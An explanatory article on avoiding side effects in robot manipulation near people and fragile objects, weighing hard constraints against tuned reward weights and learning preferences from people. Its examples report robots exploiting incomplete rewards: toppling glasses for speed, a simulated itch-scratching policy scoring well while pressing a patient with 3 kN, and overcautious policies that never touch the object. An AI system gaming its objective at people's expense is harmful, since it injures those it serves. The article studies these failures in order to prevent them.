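# Hard constraints and learned trade-offs for avoiding side effects in robot manipulation near people and fragile objects

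## Side effects in manipulation and two ways to prevent them

Robot manipulation is the use of robotic arms and hands to pick up, move, wipe or hand over objects. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) points out that most robots now at work repeat a single job in a factory. But developers are aiming at hospitals and homes, where an arm works among people and breakable things and has to avoid side effects as well as finish its task. A *side effect* is a change that the robot causes, that its task didn't require and that someone minds, such as a toppled glass. Designers have two broad ways to prevent side effects. They can give each concern a weight in the score that the robot learns to maximize, and let training settle the trade-off. Or they can set limits that the robot must respect, however much this slows it down or lowers its success rate.

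Suppose a robot arm has to fetch a mug from a table where a person is sitting and a wine glass stands near the mug. The arm should be quick, but it should also avoid collisions, keep some distance from the glass, and leave the person at ease. The distance matters even when the planned path avoids a collision, because cameras misjudge positions and a path that clears the glass by a few millimetres today may break it tomorrow.

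Each concern conflicts with speed. A fast arm has less time to stop and hits harder. The shortest path to the mug runs close to the glass, so keeping clear of the glass takes longer. People tend to dislike a fast arm near their face. The concerns also conflict with one another. On a small table, a path that keeps clear of the glass may pass right in front of the person. Moving slowly can also make the person uncomfortable, because the arm stays in front of them for longer.

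*Failing Gracefully* (2026) identifies three sources of hazard in a household robot: its body, the object it carries and, if that object is a container, the contents. In the example, the elbow can clip the glass even when the gripper is well clear of it, the mug can knock the glass over on the way back, and any coffee left in the mug can land on the person. Contact can also be indirect. Under the labelling rules of *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), a robot that has to avoid a wine bottle fails if it touches the bottle or pushes another object into it.

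### What a task reward leaves out

In machine learning, the *state* is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, such as the angles of the arm's joints, the positions of the mug, glass and person, and how full the mug is. An *action* is a single command to the robot, such as moving the gripper two centimetres to the left. A *policy* is the rule that picks the actions. Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* describes it as a mapping from the robot's state, its sensor data and its instructions to what the robot does. In practice, the policy has to work from camera images and joint readings, which show only part of the state. A *reward* is a number that scores what the robot does, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time.

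Suppose the robot is rewarded for delivering the mug, with more reward for faster delivery, and the reward does not depend on what happens to the glass. A four-second run then gets the same reward whether the glass is left standing or in pieces. If shoving the glass aside saves half a second, it increases the reward, so training will favour it.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) makes this argument with the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards only moving the box, the robot will probably knock over the vase. More generally, a reward that covers one aspect of a large environment makes the robot indifferent to all the others, so it may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on the task. A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can add a penalty for breaking it. But a room holds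 many other things the robot could damage, such as electrical sockets and walls, and it may not be feasible to list them all. The paper therefore also considers a general penalty on changing the environment.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives two versions of what the designer should have asked for. One is to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", which is a limit. The other is to perform the task while avoiding side effects "to the extent possible", which is a trade-off. The paper does not choose between them.

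In *OopsieVerse*, Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) built a simulator add-on that gives every object a health of 100 and lowers it when forces, temperatures or liquids exceed what the object tolerates. They trained two policies from scratch to place a plate, one with a reward for the task alone and one with a reward that also subtracted the damage. The policy trained on the task reward alone almost never finished the task safely, while the one penalized for damage did so in over 80% of runs. This is only one task in simulation, but the rewards differed only in the damage term, and the result matches what the vase thought experiment predicts.

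A household accident shows the same kind of omission. In early 2015, a 52-year-old woman in Changwon, South Korea, was napping on the floor while her robot vacuum cleaner was running, and it sucked in her hair. She could not switch it off, and four firefighters had to free her, according to CBS News' *Woman rescued from vacuum-bot attack* (2015). She escaped serious injury. The machine had apparently treated her hair as dust. Robot vacuums have sensors for avoiding obstacles, according to The Irish Times' *South Korean woman’s hair ‘eaten’ by robot vacuum cleaner*, but a rule about obstacles does not protect a person's hair if the machine classifies it as dirt.

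Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, use this accident to argue that side effects often come from gaps in what the designers knew. The vacuum was doing its job, perhaps optimally given its information, and the problem surfaced only after the product reached Asia, where many people rest on the floor. They also classify side effects by properties that apply to the mug example. Breaking a glass is irreversible, whereas someone can wipe up spilled coffee. Severity ranges from mild to safety-critical, so startling the reader is much less severe than hitting them. Some side effects are unavoidable because every way of doing the task causes them. Somebody then has to decide how much of the task to give up, which Saisubramanian and colleagues note is hard when the task and the harm are measured in different units,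 such as seconds and broken glass in the mug example.

### Robots that follow spoken instructions

Many newer robots use a *vision-language-action model* (VLA) as their policy, a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot motions. Figure, Unitree, Physical Intelligence and Nvidia use VLAs, according to Construction Physics. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's latest system, which pairs a VLA with a separate reasoning model that plans the steps of a task and can stop the robot safely if someone comes too close.

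The gap that Amodei and colleagues found in the reward can also occur in the instruction given to a VLA, since somebody who asks for the mug will not usually mention the glass. It can occur in the training data too, because VLAs often learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, and a robot that imitates careless demonstrations will be careless. Balaji and colleagues tested this on a real arm, using imitation policies simpler than a VLA. One policy learned from demonstrations by operators who could not see the damage they were doing. For the other, the researchers removed every demonstration in which an object lost more than a little health. The two policies finished their tasks about equally often (70% and 75%), but the share of runs with unsafe behaviour, such as toppling a fragile object or spilling water on a laptop, was 75% for the first and 15% for the second. With 20 trials per policy,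 these percentages are imprecise, but a difference in unsafe behaviour this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Success rates don't count most of these side effects. *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) tested three VLAs on 80 simulated household tasks, with 6 to 15 other objects in the space through which the arm had to move. It counted a collision when the robot shifted such an object by more than a centimetre, turned it by more than about six degrees, or kept pressing on furniture with more than 10 newtons. The best VLA completed 61% of the cluttered runs, but only 48% without a collision, so about one success in five involved a collision. Six objects, which easily fit on a dinner table, caused most of the decline in performance.

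Making robots more skilled prevents some collisions, but it does not seem to be enough on its own. Li and colleagues found that the most successful of their three policies also collided least, and they infer that competence and collision avoidance are not in tension. In a larger comparison, *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored 18 policies on a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks. Fifteen of them succeeded more than 90% of the time but still broke at least one safety requirement in 18–28% of their runs. One policy beat an older one by almost 25 percentage points on success but was safe less often (72% of runs against 77%). These figures depend on the thresholds the researchers choose. Fan and colleagues count a bystander object as disturbed at 5 millimetres, half of what Li and colleagues allow. Their scenes also contain no people, so the figures do not cover the third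 concern in the mug example.

### The example written twice

The designer of the mug-fetching arm can put all three concerns into the reward:

R = task − w1·collision − w2·closeness to glass − w3·discomfort

Here *task* is the score for delivering the mug promptly. Each other term is a *penalty*, a negative term for something unwanted, and w1, w2 and w3 are *weights*, coefficients that set how much each concern counts relative to the others. Balaji and colleagues used a reward of this form, but with a single weight on the sum of mechanical, heat and liquid damage.

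Suppose a delivered mug earns 10 points, minus one point per second, and closeness is the number of centimetres by which the arm comes inside a 10-centimetre margin around the glass. The direct path takes 4 seconds and passes 2 centimetres from the glass, so its closeness is 8. A detour takes 6 seconds and stays outside the margin. If neither path causes a collision or discomfort, the direct path scores 6 − 8·w2 and the detour scores 4. The scores are equal at w2 = 0.25, so training favours the direct path below that value and the detour above it. By choosing w2, the designer sets an exchange rate between seconds and centimetres, whether or not they intend to.

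The same goes for occasional events, because training maximizes an average. Suppose that another shortcut saves one second, worth one point, but topples the glass once in a hundred runs, and that w1 sets the penalty for toppling it at 50 points. The average loss is half a point and the average gain is one point, so the robot will take the shortcut, and a household will lose about one glass for every hundred mugs it sends for. Small error rates add up on a machine that is always moving. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day.

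The designer can also leave the reward to the task and write the three concerns as limits:

maximize *task*, subject to

- collisions = 0
- distance to the glass ≥ 10 cm
- discomfort ≤ an agreed ceiling

Each of these is a *hard constraint*, a limit that must hold however much it hurts task performance. The robot can't take the direct path, even if the detour takes a minute. To check such limits, the designer needs a *cost*, a measure of unsafe events that is kept separate from the reward. Li and colleagues use a simple cost, logging whether a collision occurred in each run alongside whether the task succeeded. They use it to evaluate finished policies, but a designer can also use a cost during training.

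The two versions differ most clearly when the concerns conflict. If the person leans forward, the detour passes close to their face and exceeds the limit on discomfort. With the weighted reward, the arm still compares 6 − 8·w2 with 4 − w3·discomfort and takes the path with the higher score, even if the person would have refused both. With the three limits, neither path is allowed, so unless there is another way round, the arm has to wait or give up on moving the mug. The limits also require quantities that can be measured. A distance of ten centimetres is easy to state and fairly easy to check, but discomfort can't be measured directly, so the designer has to use a proxy, something like the arm's speed and its distance from the person.

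A *learned trade-off* is a balance that results from training on a weighted reward, or on people's feedback, with no stated limit. Designers take four approaches, which range from learned trade-offs to hard constraints. Some keep the single reward and tune w1, w2 and w3 until the arm behaves acceptably. Others prefer to have the robot learn the balance from people, because they think the person at the table knows better than the designer what bothers them. A third group trains the policy to maximize task reward while keeping the expected total cost within a stated limit, a set-up known as a constrained Markov decision process. A fourth group enforces limits while the robot moves by adding a safety filter, a program that checks each command before it reaches the motors and changes any that would break a limit.

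## The case for one reward with tuned weights

Keeping everything in one reward and tuning w1, w2 and w3 is the simplest of the four approaches. The reward can include any concern that someone can measure or simulate, from contact force to the stress inside a block of tofu. A designer who notices a missing concern can add a term for it and train again with the same software. Standard learning algorithms maximize a single number, so the designer doesn't have to choose a budget or use a solver that handles constraints. In *ContactRL*, for example, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to take objects from people's hands using soft actor-critic, a common learning algorithm, with the default settings of a public software library.

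Penalties can also guide the robot before it has done any harm. If the score drops only when a glass topples, it doesn't distinguish near misses from runs in which the arm stayed well clear. A penalty on closeness lowers the score of near misses, so training can move the arm away from the glass before the first accident.

Perhaps the best argument for weights is that they let the robot accept a trivial harm for a large gain. Suppose the quick path to the mug comes one millimetre inside the 10-centimetre margin around the glass, and the only path that stays outside the margin takes a minute. Under a hard constraint, the arm has to take the slow path. With w2 at 1, the millimetre lowers the reward by a tenth of a point and the delay would lower it by 56 points, so the arm takes the quick path, which is what almost anyone at the table would want.

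Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019) make a similar argument about force in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Hammering a nail or turning a lever takes a brief burst of high force, and a cap on motor torque that allows the burst also allows the same force during the rest of the movement. To cap the total force in a run instead, the designer would have to know in advance the least force that the task requires. Huang and colleagues prefer to add the task reward and a penalty for force together. If a task is very important, the designer gives it a higher reward, and the robot may then be less gentle in doing it.

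This also makes people uneasy about weights, because a high enough task reward might justify hurting someone. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) is mostly critical of how researchers design rewards, but it gives a good answer to this worry. A penalty on fuel use could in principle discourage a car from accelerating to avoid a collision. If fuel use and collisions are both weighted correctly, though, the fuel saved is tiny next to the harm of a crash, so it should almost never change what the car does. On this view, a robot that hurts people to save time has the wrong weights, and the remedy is to correct them.

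### A handover policy with four terms

Handovers suit this approach because the designer can't forbid contact. Mulkana and colleagues wanted an arm to pick a small object, such as a screw, out of a person's open palm. The gripper can hardly avoid touching the hand, so the force of the contact matters. They counted a force above 50 newtons as a violation, reasoning that it would cause discomfort, though the force people tolerate depends on the part of the body, among other things.

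Their reward is a weighted sum of four terms:

- *Reach* gives 500 points when the gripper makes contact. Until then it subtracts the distance to the hand.
- *Force* gives 50 − F points for a contact of F newtons, and nothing without contact.
- *Jerk* discourages abrupt changes from one step to the next.
- *Proximity* encourages large steps far from the hand and small steps close to it.

The paper writes the force term as two cases, one below the 50-newton threshold and one above it, but both simplify to 50 − F. A touch of 10 newtons therefore earns 40 points and a touch of 60 newtons loses 10, and only the sign changes at the threshold. Training makes this robot gentle because a lighter touch always scores higher. The final reward gives the force term a weight of 2. Leaving aside jerk and proximity, a single touch of 100 newtons still scores 500 − 2·50 = 400, which is far better than never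 reaching the hand, so a violation is worthwhile if the alternative is to fail.

Mulkana and colleagues trained policies with five sets of weights and ran each for 1,000 simulated handovers:

| Reach | Force | Jerk | Proximity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52% of runs above 50 N |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 13% of runs above 50 N |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | overcautious movement |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | steadier speed, but still an abrupt approach |
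| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2% of runs above 50 N; median peak force below 10 N |

Adding the force term cut violations by three quarters without slowing the robot, so there was almost no trade-off at this stage. Training on reach alone had given the policy no incentive to be gentle. Doubling the force weight then made the robot overcautious. The final reward keeps the doubled weight but includes jerk and proximity terms, and it produced the fastest safe handovers of the five. Those terms probably helped the robot learn to approach gently, so it no longer had to hold back. This suggests that adding information to the reward may fix overcaution. It also means that a weight has to be judged together with the other terms, since a force weight of 2 was too high in one reward and about right in another.

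The 0.2% figure is rough. Mulkana and colleagues also describe the result as one violation in 1,000 episodes, which would be 0.1%, and with so few violations the true rate could be several times higher. Even that would be a very large improvement from 52%.

They also compared their policy with two that they trained under an explicit constraint, and neither was safer or more successful. One used a multiplier, a weight on unsafe events that training raises while the robot exceeds its budget for them. It matched the tuned reward's violation rate of 0.2% but completed only 56% of handovers, against 87% for the tuned reward. The other had a violation rate of 2.4% and a success rate of 33%.

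The tests with people are weaker evidence for tuned weights than they seem. Twelve participants took part in 360 handovers with a real arm, and the force stayed below 10 newtons in all of them. But a safety filter also capped the energy of the arm's movement. Mulkana and colleagues added the filter because the policy alone could not guarantee safety in simulations with some randomness in the robot's actions. The participants had also been told to act cautiously, and some moved their hands slightly to help the robot complete the pickup. The trials show that a tuned policy and a filter work well together, but they provide little evidence of how the policy would perform without one.

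### More weights and softer objects

In *GentleHumanoid*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot for hugging people, helping them stand up and holding balloons. Their reward has 12 terms, with weights from 0.0005 to 10. Three terms concern gentleness, and the other nine concern following the intended motion and staying upright. The largest weight, 10, belongs to a term for how long the feet spend in the air, while the penalty for unsafe force has a weight of 6. The terms have different units and typical sizes, so a reader can't tell from the weights alone which concern will take priority when they conflict.

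The unsafe-force penalty differs from the one in ContactRL. During training, Lu and colleagues varied the force limit between 5 and 15 newtons, and the robot received a fixed penalty whenever the interaction force exceeded the current limit by more than 10 newtons. They allowed this margin to keep the robot from becoming overcautious. Because the penalty is fixed, a force of 30 newtons receives the same penalty as one of 100. The overall reward still varies with force because another term rewards the robot when its contact forces match those of a simulated arm on springs.

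Lu and colleagues relied partly on the weights to make the robot gentle, but they also capped the force with which the springs pull the simulated arm towards its target, and rewarded the robot for moving like that arm. The robot therefore learns to imitate behaviour that stays within this limit, but nothing enforces the limit on the real machine. In tests on the real robot, forces occasionally exceeded it by 1–3 newtons.

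The results are still good. When the researchers pushed the robot's arm with a force gauge, two comparison policies resisted with peak forces of about 25 and 51 newtons, while the gentle policy, with its force limit set to 10 newtons, gave way at 5 to 15. With the limit set to 5 newtons, it held a balloon that both of the others squeezed until the robot lost its balance. The limit is one of the policy's inputs, so a user can adjust the learned trade-off without retraining, for example to get a softer hug or firmer support.

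Training a robot to handle fragile objects requires a measure of harm to the object, and the robot often can't sense that harm. Ikemura, Dong and colleagues solved this for tofu by training in simulation, where software can compute the stress at every point inside the block (*Sim-to-Real Gentle Manipulation of Deformable and Fragile Objects with Stress-Guided Reinforcement Learning*). The resulting policy needs only a camera and the robot's own position readings.

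The stress penalty Ikemura and colleagues chose for tofu shows how much thought a single term can take. Tofu breaks where the stress is highest, but in simulation the maximum stress fluctuates too much to learn from. The average is steadier but hides local damage. In one of their examples, gripping the whole block firmly and pinching one corner produced almost the same average stress (1,125 and 1,153 pascals), while the maximum was about 60% higher for the pinch. They therefore blended the average with the median of the most stressed tenth of the block, and squared the result to penalize high stress disproportionately.

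They report that their method reduced stress by 36.5% compared with a policy trained on the task alone. But nothing in the reward keeps the stress below the point at which the tofu breaks, and their simulated success rates count a pickup even if it damaged the block. Some of the reduction comes from two training aids: 20 human demonstrations for each task and a period of practice on a rigid block. Among policies that had both aids, adding the penalty lowered the stress in the worst-affected 5% of a cylindrical block by 24% when the robot picked it up, but brought no improvement when the robot pushed it.

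With the stress penalty and neither aid, the robot never picked up the tofu, although it succeeded 90% of the time without the penalty. Any grip causes some stress, and the robot can avoid all stress by never touching the tofu.

Huang and colleagues described this problem in 2019, in work on a robot hand with touch sensors. They penalized impact, defined as an increase in force from one moment to the next, so a push that built up to 20 newtons over several seconds would be penalized less than one that did so in a fraction of a second. They also made the penalty for light contact nearly zero. Their formula deducts about 0.1 points for an increase of one unit and about 3.9 for an increase of four. Even so, policies reliably learned to avoid contact altogether, because the robot received the penalty many times before it first earned the task reward.

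To fix this, they added a reward for curiosity. A set of neural networks learned to predict the impact penalty, and the robot earned extra reward when the prediction was wrong, provided the penalty was small. This encouraged the robot to keep touching things lightly until it could predict the penalty for light contact. Rewarding surprise at anything that happened in the scene worked less well.

Demonstrations, practice on a tougher object, and curiosity can each keep a gentleness penalty from suppressing the task. So can rewarding gentle contact as well as penalizing hard contact, as ContactRL does. The problem seems solvable, but solving it takes more design work than adding a term and choosing its weight.

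### Tuning by trial and error

The main objection to tuned weights is that designers find them by trial and error. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and asked some of the researchers how they had designed their rewards. Researchers described the process for eight papers, and in every case they had written a weighted sum and adjusted it by hand until the car drove satisfactorily. From informal conversations, Knox and colleagues suspect that the practice is just as common in other fields.

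They worry about overfitting. A designer tunes the weights while watching one learning algorithm, usually in short training runs, and then uses the reward in longer runs and in situations that nobody has checked. They add that tuning biases comparisons between algorithms, because the reward suits the one the designer used. This concern applies to the comparison in ContactRL, where Mulkana and colleagues tried five sets of weights for their own method but describe no similar search for the two constrained methods. The gap in success rates may therefore partly reflect the extra tuning.

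Tuning can also leave a reward with implications its designer would reject. Knox and colleagues could check nine of the driving rewards by comparing two imaginary trips. In one, the car drives well and crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards scored the crash higher.

They then found, for each reward, the highest crash rate at which driving still scores as well as staying parked. Even for the most cautious of the nine, that rate was about 2,000 times that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. Only one of the nine was for a racing game, where crashes matter less.

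The same check works on the mug example. A prompt delivery earns 6 points, doing nothing earns 0, and toppling the glass incurs a penalty of 50. If the arm topples the glass in a fraction q of its runs, it averages 6 − 50q points, which is positive as long as q is below 12%. A designer who chose 50 because it sounded severe has in effect decided that fetching mugs is worthwhile even if the arm knocks over the glass on every ninth trip. Lowering the tolerable rate to one in 10,000 would require a penalty of 60,000 points. Whether weights that large can substitute for a constraint is a separate mathematical question.

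Defenders of tuned weights can reply that these rewards are badly designed, and that a few lines of arithmetic can expose them. Knox and colleagues also consider a practical excuse for low crash penalties: a car facing a severe penalty may learn never to move. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. If designers did this routinely, the most glaring errors would probably disappear.

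A subtler problem is that the early guidance that makes penalties attractive can also teach the wrong behaviour. At least 13 of the 19 driving papers rewarded behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, as well as the outcomes that people care about. One of the resulting cars stuck to the middle of the track even when another line would have been faster. The penalty on closeness to the glass has the same weakness. Closeness matters only because it makes breakage more likely, but an arm penalised for closeness will also keep its distance from a steel bottle that it could safely brush against, unless the designer distinguishes the bottle from the glass.

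Experienced designers seem to make these mistakes too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) cites a 2023 paper by Booth and colleagues, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, for the conclusion that reward design is laborious and error-prone even for experts. Booth and colleagues name two kinds of misdesign in their subtitle, overfitting and invalid task specifications, which are close to what Knox and colleagues had found in the driving papers.

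### Letting software do the tuning

If the problem is that people adjust weights by hand, software might do it better. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025) point out in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* that rewards for walking robots can have as many as 16 terms, and that changing one setting may require four more training runs. Their method, ROGER, adjusts the weights automatically during training. The designer sets a threshold for each penalty, such as a maximum tilt of about 10 degrees. ROGER divides the current penalty by its threshold, squares the result, and shifts that share of the total weight from the task to the penalty. At a tilt of 5 degrees, the task has three quarters of the weight. At 10 degrees it has none, so the robot learns only to stop tilting.

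In simulation, a 60-kilogram four-legged robot exceeded its tilt limits once in 50,000 time steps of training with ROGER. A fixed penalty that the researchers had chosen through a systematic search did almost as well, with three violations in 25,000 steps. The two methods differed more in speed. The researchers report that the robot's final walking speed was 50% higher with ROGER, but the speeds they give (0.6 and about 0.3 metres per second) would make it twice as fast. A real robot of the same kind then learned to walk from scratch five times, in about an hour each time, without falling.

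This is good evidence that adjusting weights during training can beat fixing them beforehand. It's less clear that it would help the mug-fetching arm. The experiments involve walking and hopping, and the researchers say ROGER only handles limits on the robot's own body, such as its tilt or torque, so it doesn't yet cover the distance to a glass or a person. Its guarantees also assume that the best behaviour incurs no penalty, but a handover has to touch the hand and so incurs one. ROGER did well on a simulated hopping robot that violated this and other assumptions, but without a guarantee that the robot would stay upright.

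ROGER also drops part of the tuned-weights approach it is meant to support. The designer sets thresholds instead of weights, and at a threshold the task has no weight in the reward. This is close to training under a constraint, even though the method still uses a weighted reward.

Other researchers have language models write the reward. The model is given a description of the task, often along with the simulator's source code, and writes several rewards as short programs. The system trains a policy on each, reports the results to the model, and asks for improved versions. In one run with Eureka, an early method of this kind, the model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button, and the resulting policies had success rates from 0% to 89%. A person would need days to try as many rewards as such a system can. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the rewards these systems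 produce typically score far above those that people write.

The same paper introduces BIRD, a benchmark for comparing these methods on equal terms. It covers 21 simulated tasks, including tabletop manipulation and care tasks such as feeding and scratching an itch. The researchers found that most of the generated rewards are weighted sums, and that later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients. The language model therefore does much the same work as the driving researchers, only faster. The researchers also tested 30 refinements, some from earlier papers and some their own, and only four clearly helped.

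BIRD also shows that a successful search can still produce a dangerous policy. One policy for scratching a patient's itch reached at least 75% on the task's built-in reward, which the researchers used as a reference. At one point it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and 60 times the threshold in ContactRL. On a real arm, this would cause severe pain at the least. The reference reward already included terms for contact force, but they either did not lower the score enough or did not measure the right thing. A separate score for patients' preferences, supplied with the same set of tasks, did rate the policy poorly.

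Lu and colleagues point out that contact forces in physics simulators are often noisy, so the exact figure may be inaccurate. It also comes from a single example, and the paper doesn't report how often forces like this occur. But automated tuning was supposed to prevent this kind of failure, and the methods that rank candidates by a task score would have counted this policy as a success.

To find out how common such mismatches are, the BIRD study had people watch 257 clips of trained policies and judge whether the robot had completed the task and whether it had done so naturally, meaning in the way they would expect. Their judgements of completion agreed closely with the benchmark's score in simple tabletop tasks (a correlation of 0.78) but much less in the care tasks (0.36), partly because force is hard to see on video. Of the 75 clips the raters considered largely successful, 11 looked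 clearly unnatural.

The study had only two raters, both of whom helped write the paper, and only 24 clips received a completion rating from both. The percentages could easily change with a larger, more independent group. The 3-kilonewton figure doesn't depend on the raters' judgement because it came from the simulator.

The itch-scratching reward probably does need a stronger force term, as a defender of tuned weights would say. In ContactRL, adding a force term removed most of the violations. But someone has to notice the problem first, and an automated search gives people fewer chances to watch the robot. Using a model as the judge does not fully solve this. The model that scored clips for BIRD was about as accurate as people on poor policies but much less accurate on the best ones, where its average error almost doubled.

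Force is also an easy case, because a simulator can measure it. The two raters mostly agreed on whether a robot had done its task (a correlation of 0.83), but agreed much less on whether it had moved naturally (0.54). The BIRD researchers expect stronger search methods to widen the gap between score and naturalness, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. A designer who can't write a formula for naturalness will have to get that feedback from people.

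## The case for learning the trade-off from people

The case for learning the trade-off from people is that they can reveal it even when they can't put it into numbers. Few people could say how many extra seconds they would accept for another centimetre of clearance between a robot arm and their wine glass. But they would notice if the arm came too close, and they could push it away, choose between two motions, or show the robot how to carry a mug.

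Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, also point out that objectives differ between users and that one user's objective can change between tasks and even from day to day. Someone might not mind a fast arm near a plastic cup at breakfast but want it well clear of the crystal at dinner. A single factory setting for w2 can't suit both situations, and no designer can retune the reward in every home.

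### Learning from a push

When someone pushes a typical compliant arm, it gives way and then returns to its planned path, so they have to keep pushing. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treat the push as evidence that the weights are wrong. Their software bends the rest of the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, and assumes that the person wanted the bent path. It then compares the two paths on each *feature*, a quantity that has a weight in the reward, such as closeness to the glass. The weights change as follows:

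new weights = old weights + α · (features of corrected path − features of planned path)

Here α sets how much a single push changes the weights. The robot replans with the new weights while it is still moving, so the push affects the rest of the task.

In the mug reward, closeness lowers the score, so w2 rises when the corrected path keeps further from the glass. Suppose w2 starts at 0.1 and the weight on time stays fixed. The direct path then scores 6 − 8·0.1 = 5.2 and the detour scores 4, so the arm takes the direct path. The person pushes the arm away from the glass, and the corrected path has a closeness of 3, down from 8. With α at 0.04, w2 rises by 0.04·(8 − 3) = 0.2, to 0.3. The direct path now scores 3.6, so the arm takes the detour.

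Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with 10 people and a seven-joint arm carrying a cup. The arm started with the wrong weights, so it tilted the cup, lifted it too high above the table, or carried it over a laptop. Participants spent less time and effort correcting the learning arm than an arm that gave way and then resumed its old path. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning arm's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, against 1.7 for the other arm, but they did not find the learning arm more predictable.

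This is good evidence that people can teach a robot a preference by pushing it, but weaker evidence that the robot learns their own preference. To measure success, the researchers chose the desired path themselves and showed it to the participants. Each task also had only two features, speed and the one that needed correcting, so the robot was unlikely to adjust the wrong weight.

A push is harder to interpret when there are more features. Moving the arm away from the glass may bring it closer to the person, and the update would then lower w3, as if the person didn't mind having the arm nearby. Losey and colleagues simulated a clumsy user who wanted the cup carried lower but tended to pull it towards their own body. The user had to correct the robot during 5.24 time steps on average when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated only the weight of the feature that had changed most.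 Updating only one weight works when the largest change is the one the person intended, which won't always be the case.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Corrections require someone to be present when the robot goes wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead uses the reward the designer wrote, which is available earlier. Designers check a reward in the situations they have thought of, so the written weights are evidence of what they intended only as far as those situations test the weights.

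The software considers many sets of weights that the designer might have intended. It works out how the written reward makes the robot behave in the training situations, and treats a candidate set as more probable if that behaviour scores well under it. Formally, the probability that a designer writes a given reward grows exponentially with β times the intended reward that the resulting behaviour earns in training, where β is the designer's skill. The robot then chooses the path with the best worst-case score across a sample of the candidates.

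Suppose the designer tested the mug reward only on tables without laptops and gave laptops a weight of zero. Any other laptop weight would have produced the same behaviour in those tests, so they are no evidence that zero is right. Suppose the penalty per unit of closeness to a laptop could be −1 (a bonus), 0 or 1, with equal probability. If the direct path has a closeness of 8, it scores 14, 6 or −2, while a detour that avoids the laptop always scores 4. A robot that maximises its average score takes the direct path, which averages 6, just as it would if the laptop didn't matter. A robot that maximises its worst-case score takes the detour, because the direct path could score −2. Uncertainty about the weights therefore protects the laptop only if the robot also plans cautiously.

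Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on simulated grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also contained 5% lava, which the designer had not considered. When the robot had a feature for each terrain, it reliably avoided lava that a robot following the written reward would cross. The results were similar in a harder version, where the robot had 50 raw sensor values for each square and no feature for lava. But all the methods did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier could label lava as a target, and caution about the weights is less useful once the robot has mistaken a hazard for something familiar. The robot vacuum made a similar mistake when it treated a woman's hair as dust.

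These experiments involved no human designers and took place in a grid, which is much simpler than a kitchen. The method can also make a robot too cautious, because it avoids new things even when they are good. In a home, where people put down new things every day, the arm might waste a lot of time steering around harmless objects. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

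He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, developed a program that searches for simulated situations in which the designer's response would reveal most about the reward weights the designer intends. The designer then revises the reward to work in those situations. The researchers tested the program with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who designed rewards for a simplified driving task over four rounds. They counted violations of seven criteria, such as collisions and leaving the track, in situations not used in those rounds. The experts' rewards led to fewer violations when the program chose the situations than when the experts received random ones or the most crowded ones. The task was driving, but a simulator could vary the objects on a table in the same way.

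He and Dragan give two reasons for not making the seven criteria hard constraints. First, some violations are justified. A car should brake hard at the sight of an accident, for example, even if this is uncomfortable. That is a good reason not to set a hard limit on braking, but it doesn't justify trading collision avoidance against other goals. Second, the criteria miss some bad behaviour, such as tailgating. In some of the situations that the experts rated as the clearest failures, including several near-crashes, the car broke none of the criteria. The second reason is stronger, and it suggests that designers should consult people even if they also set limits.

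### Learning from comparisons

Choosing between two motions takes less effort than pushing an arm, and people can do it from videos. The standard method assumes that people usually choose the motion with the higher reward, but sometimes make mistakes:

probability of choosing A over B = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Training adjusts the weights to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula gives a 23% chance that someone will choose the detour over the direct path when w2 is 0.1, and a 60% chance when w2 is 0.3. A person choosing the detour is therefore evidence for a higher w2.

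Further comparisons can narrow the range. Suppose a third path takes 5 seconds and has a closeness of 2. It scores 5 − 2·w2, which beats the detour only if w2 is below 0.5. Someone who prefers the detour to the direct path, but prefers this third path to the detour, has shown that a centimetre is worth between a quarter and half a second to them. (This assumes that neither choice was a mistake.)

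Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, derived comparisons like these from 876 physical corrections that 120 people made to a moving robot. They assumed that each person preferred the corrected motion to the one the robot planned, and compared the two motions at 30 matching points. They also compared moments before each correction, testing the assumption that people's opinion of a motion falls steadily until they intervene and the alternative that it peaks and then drops.

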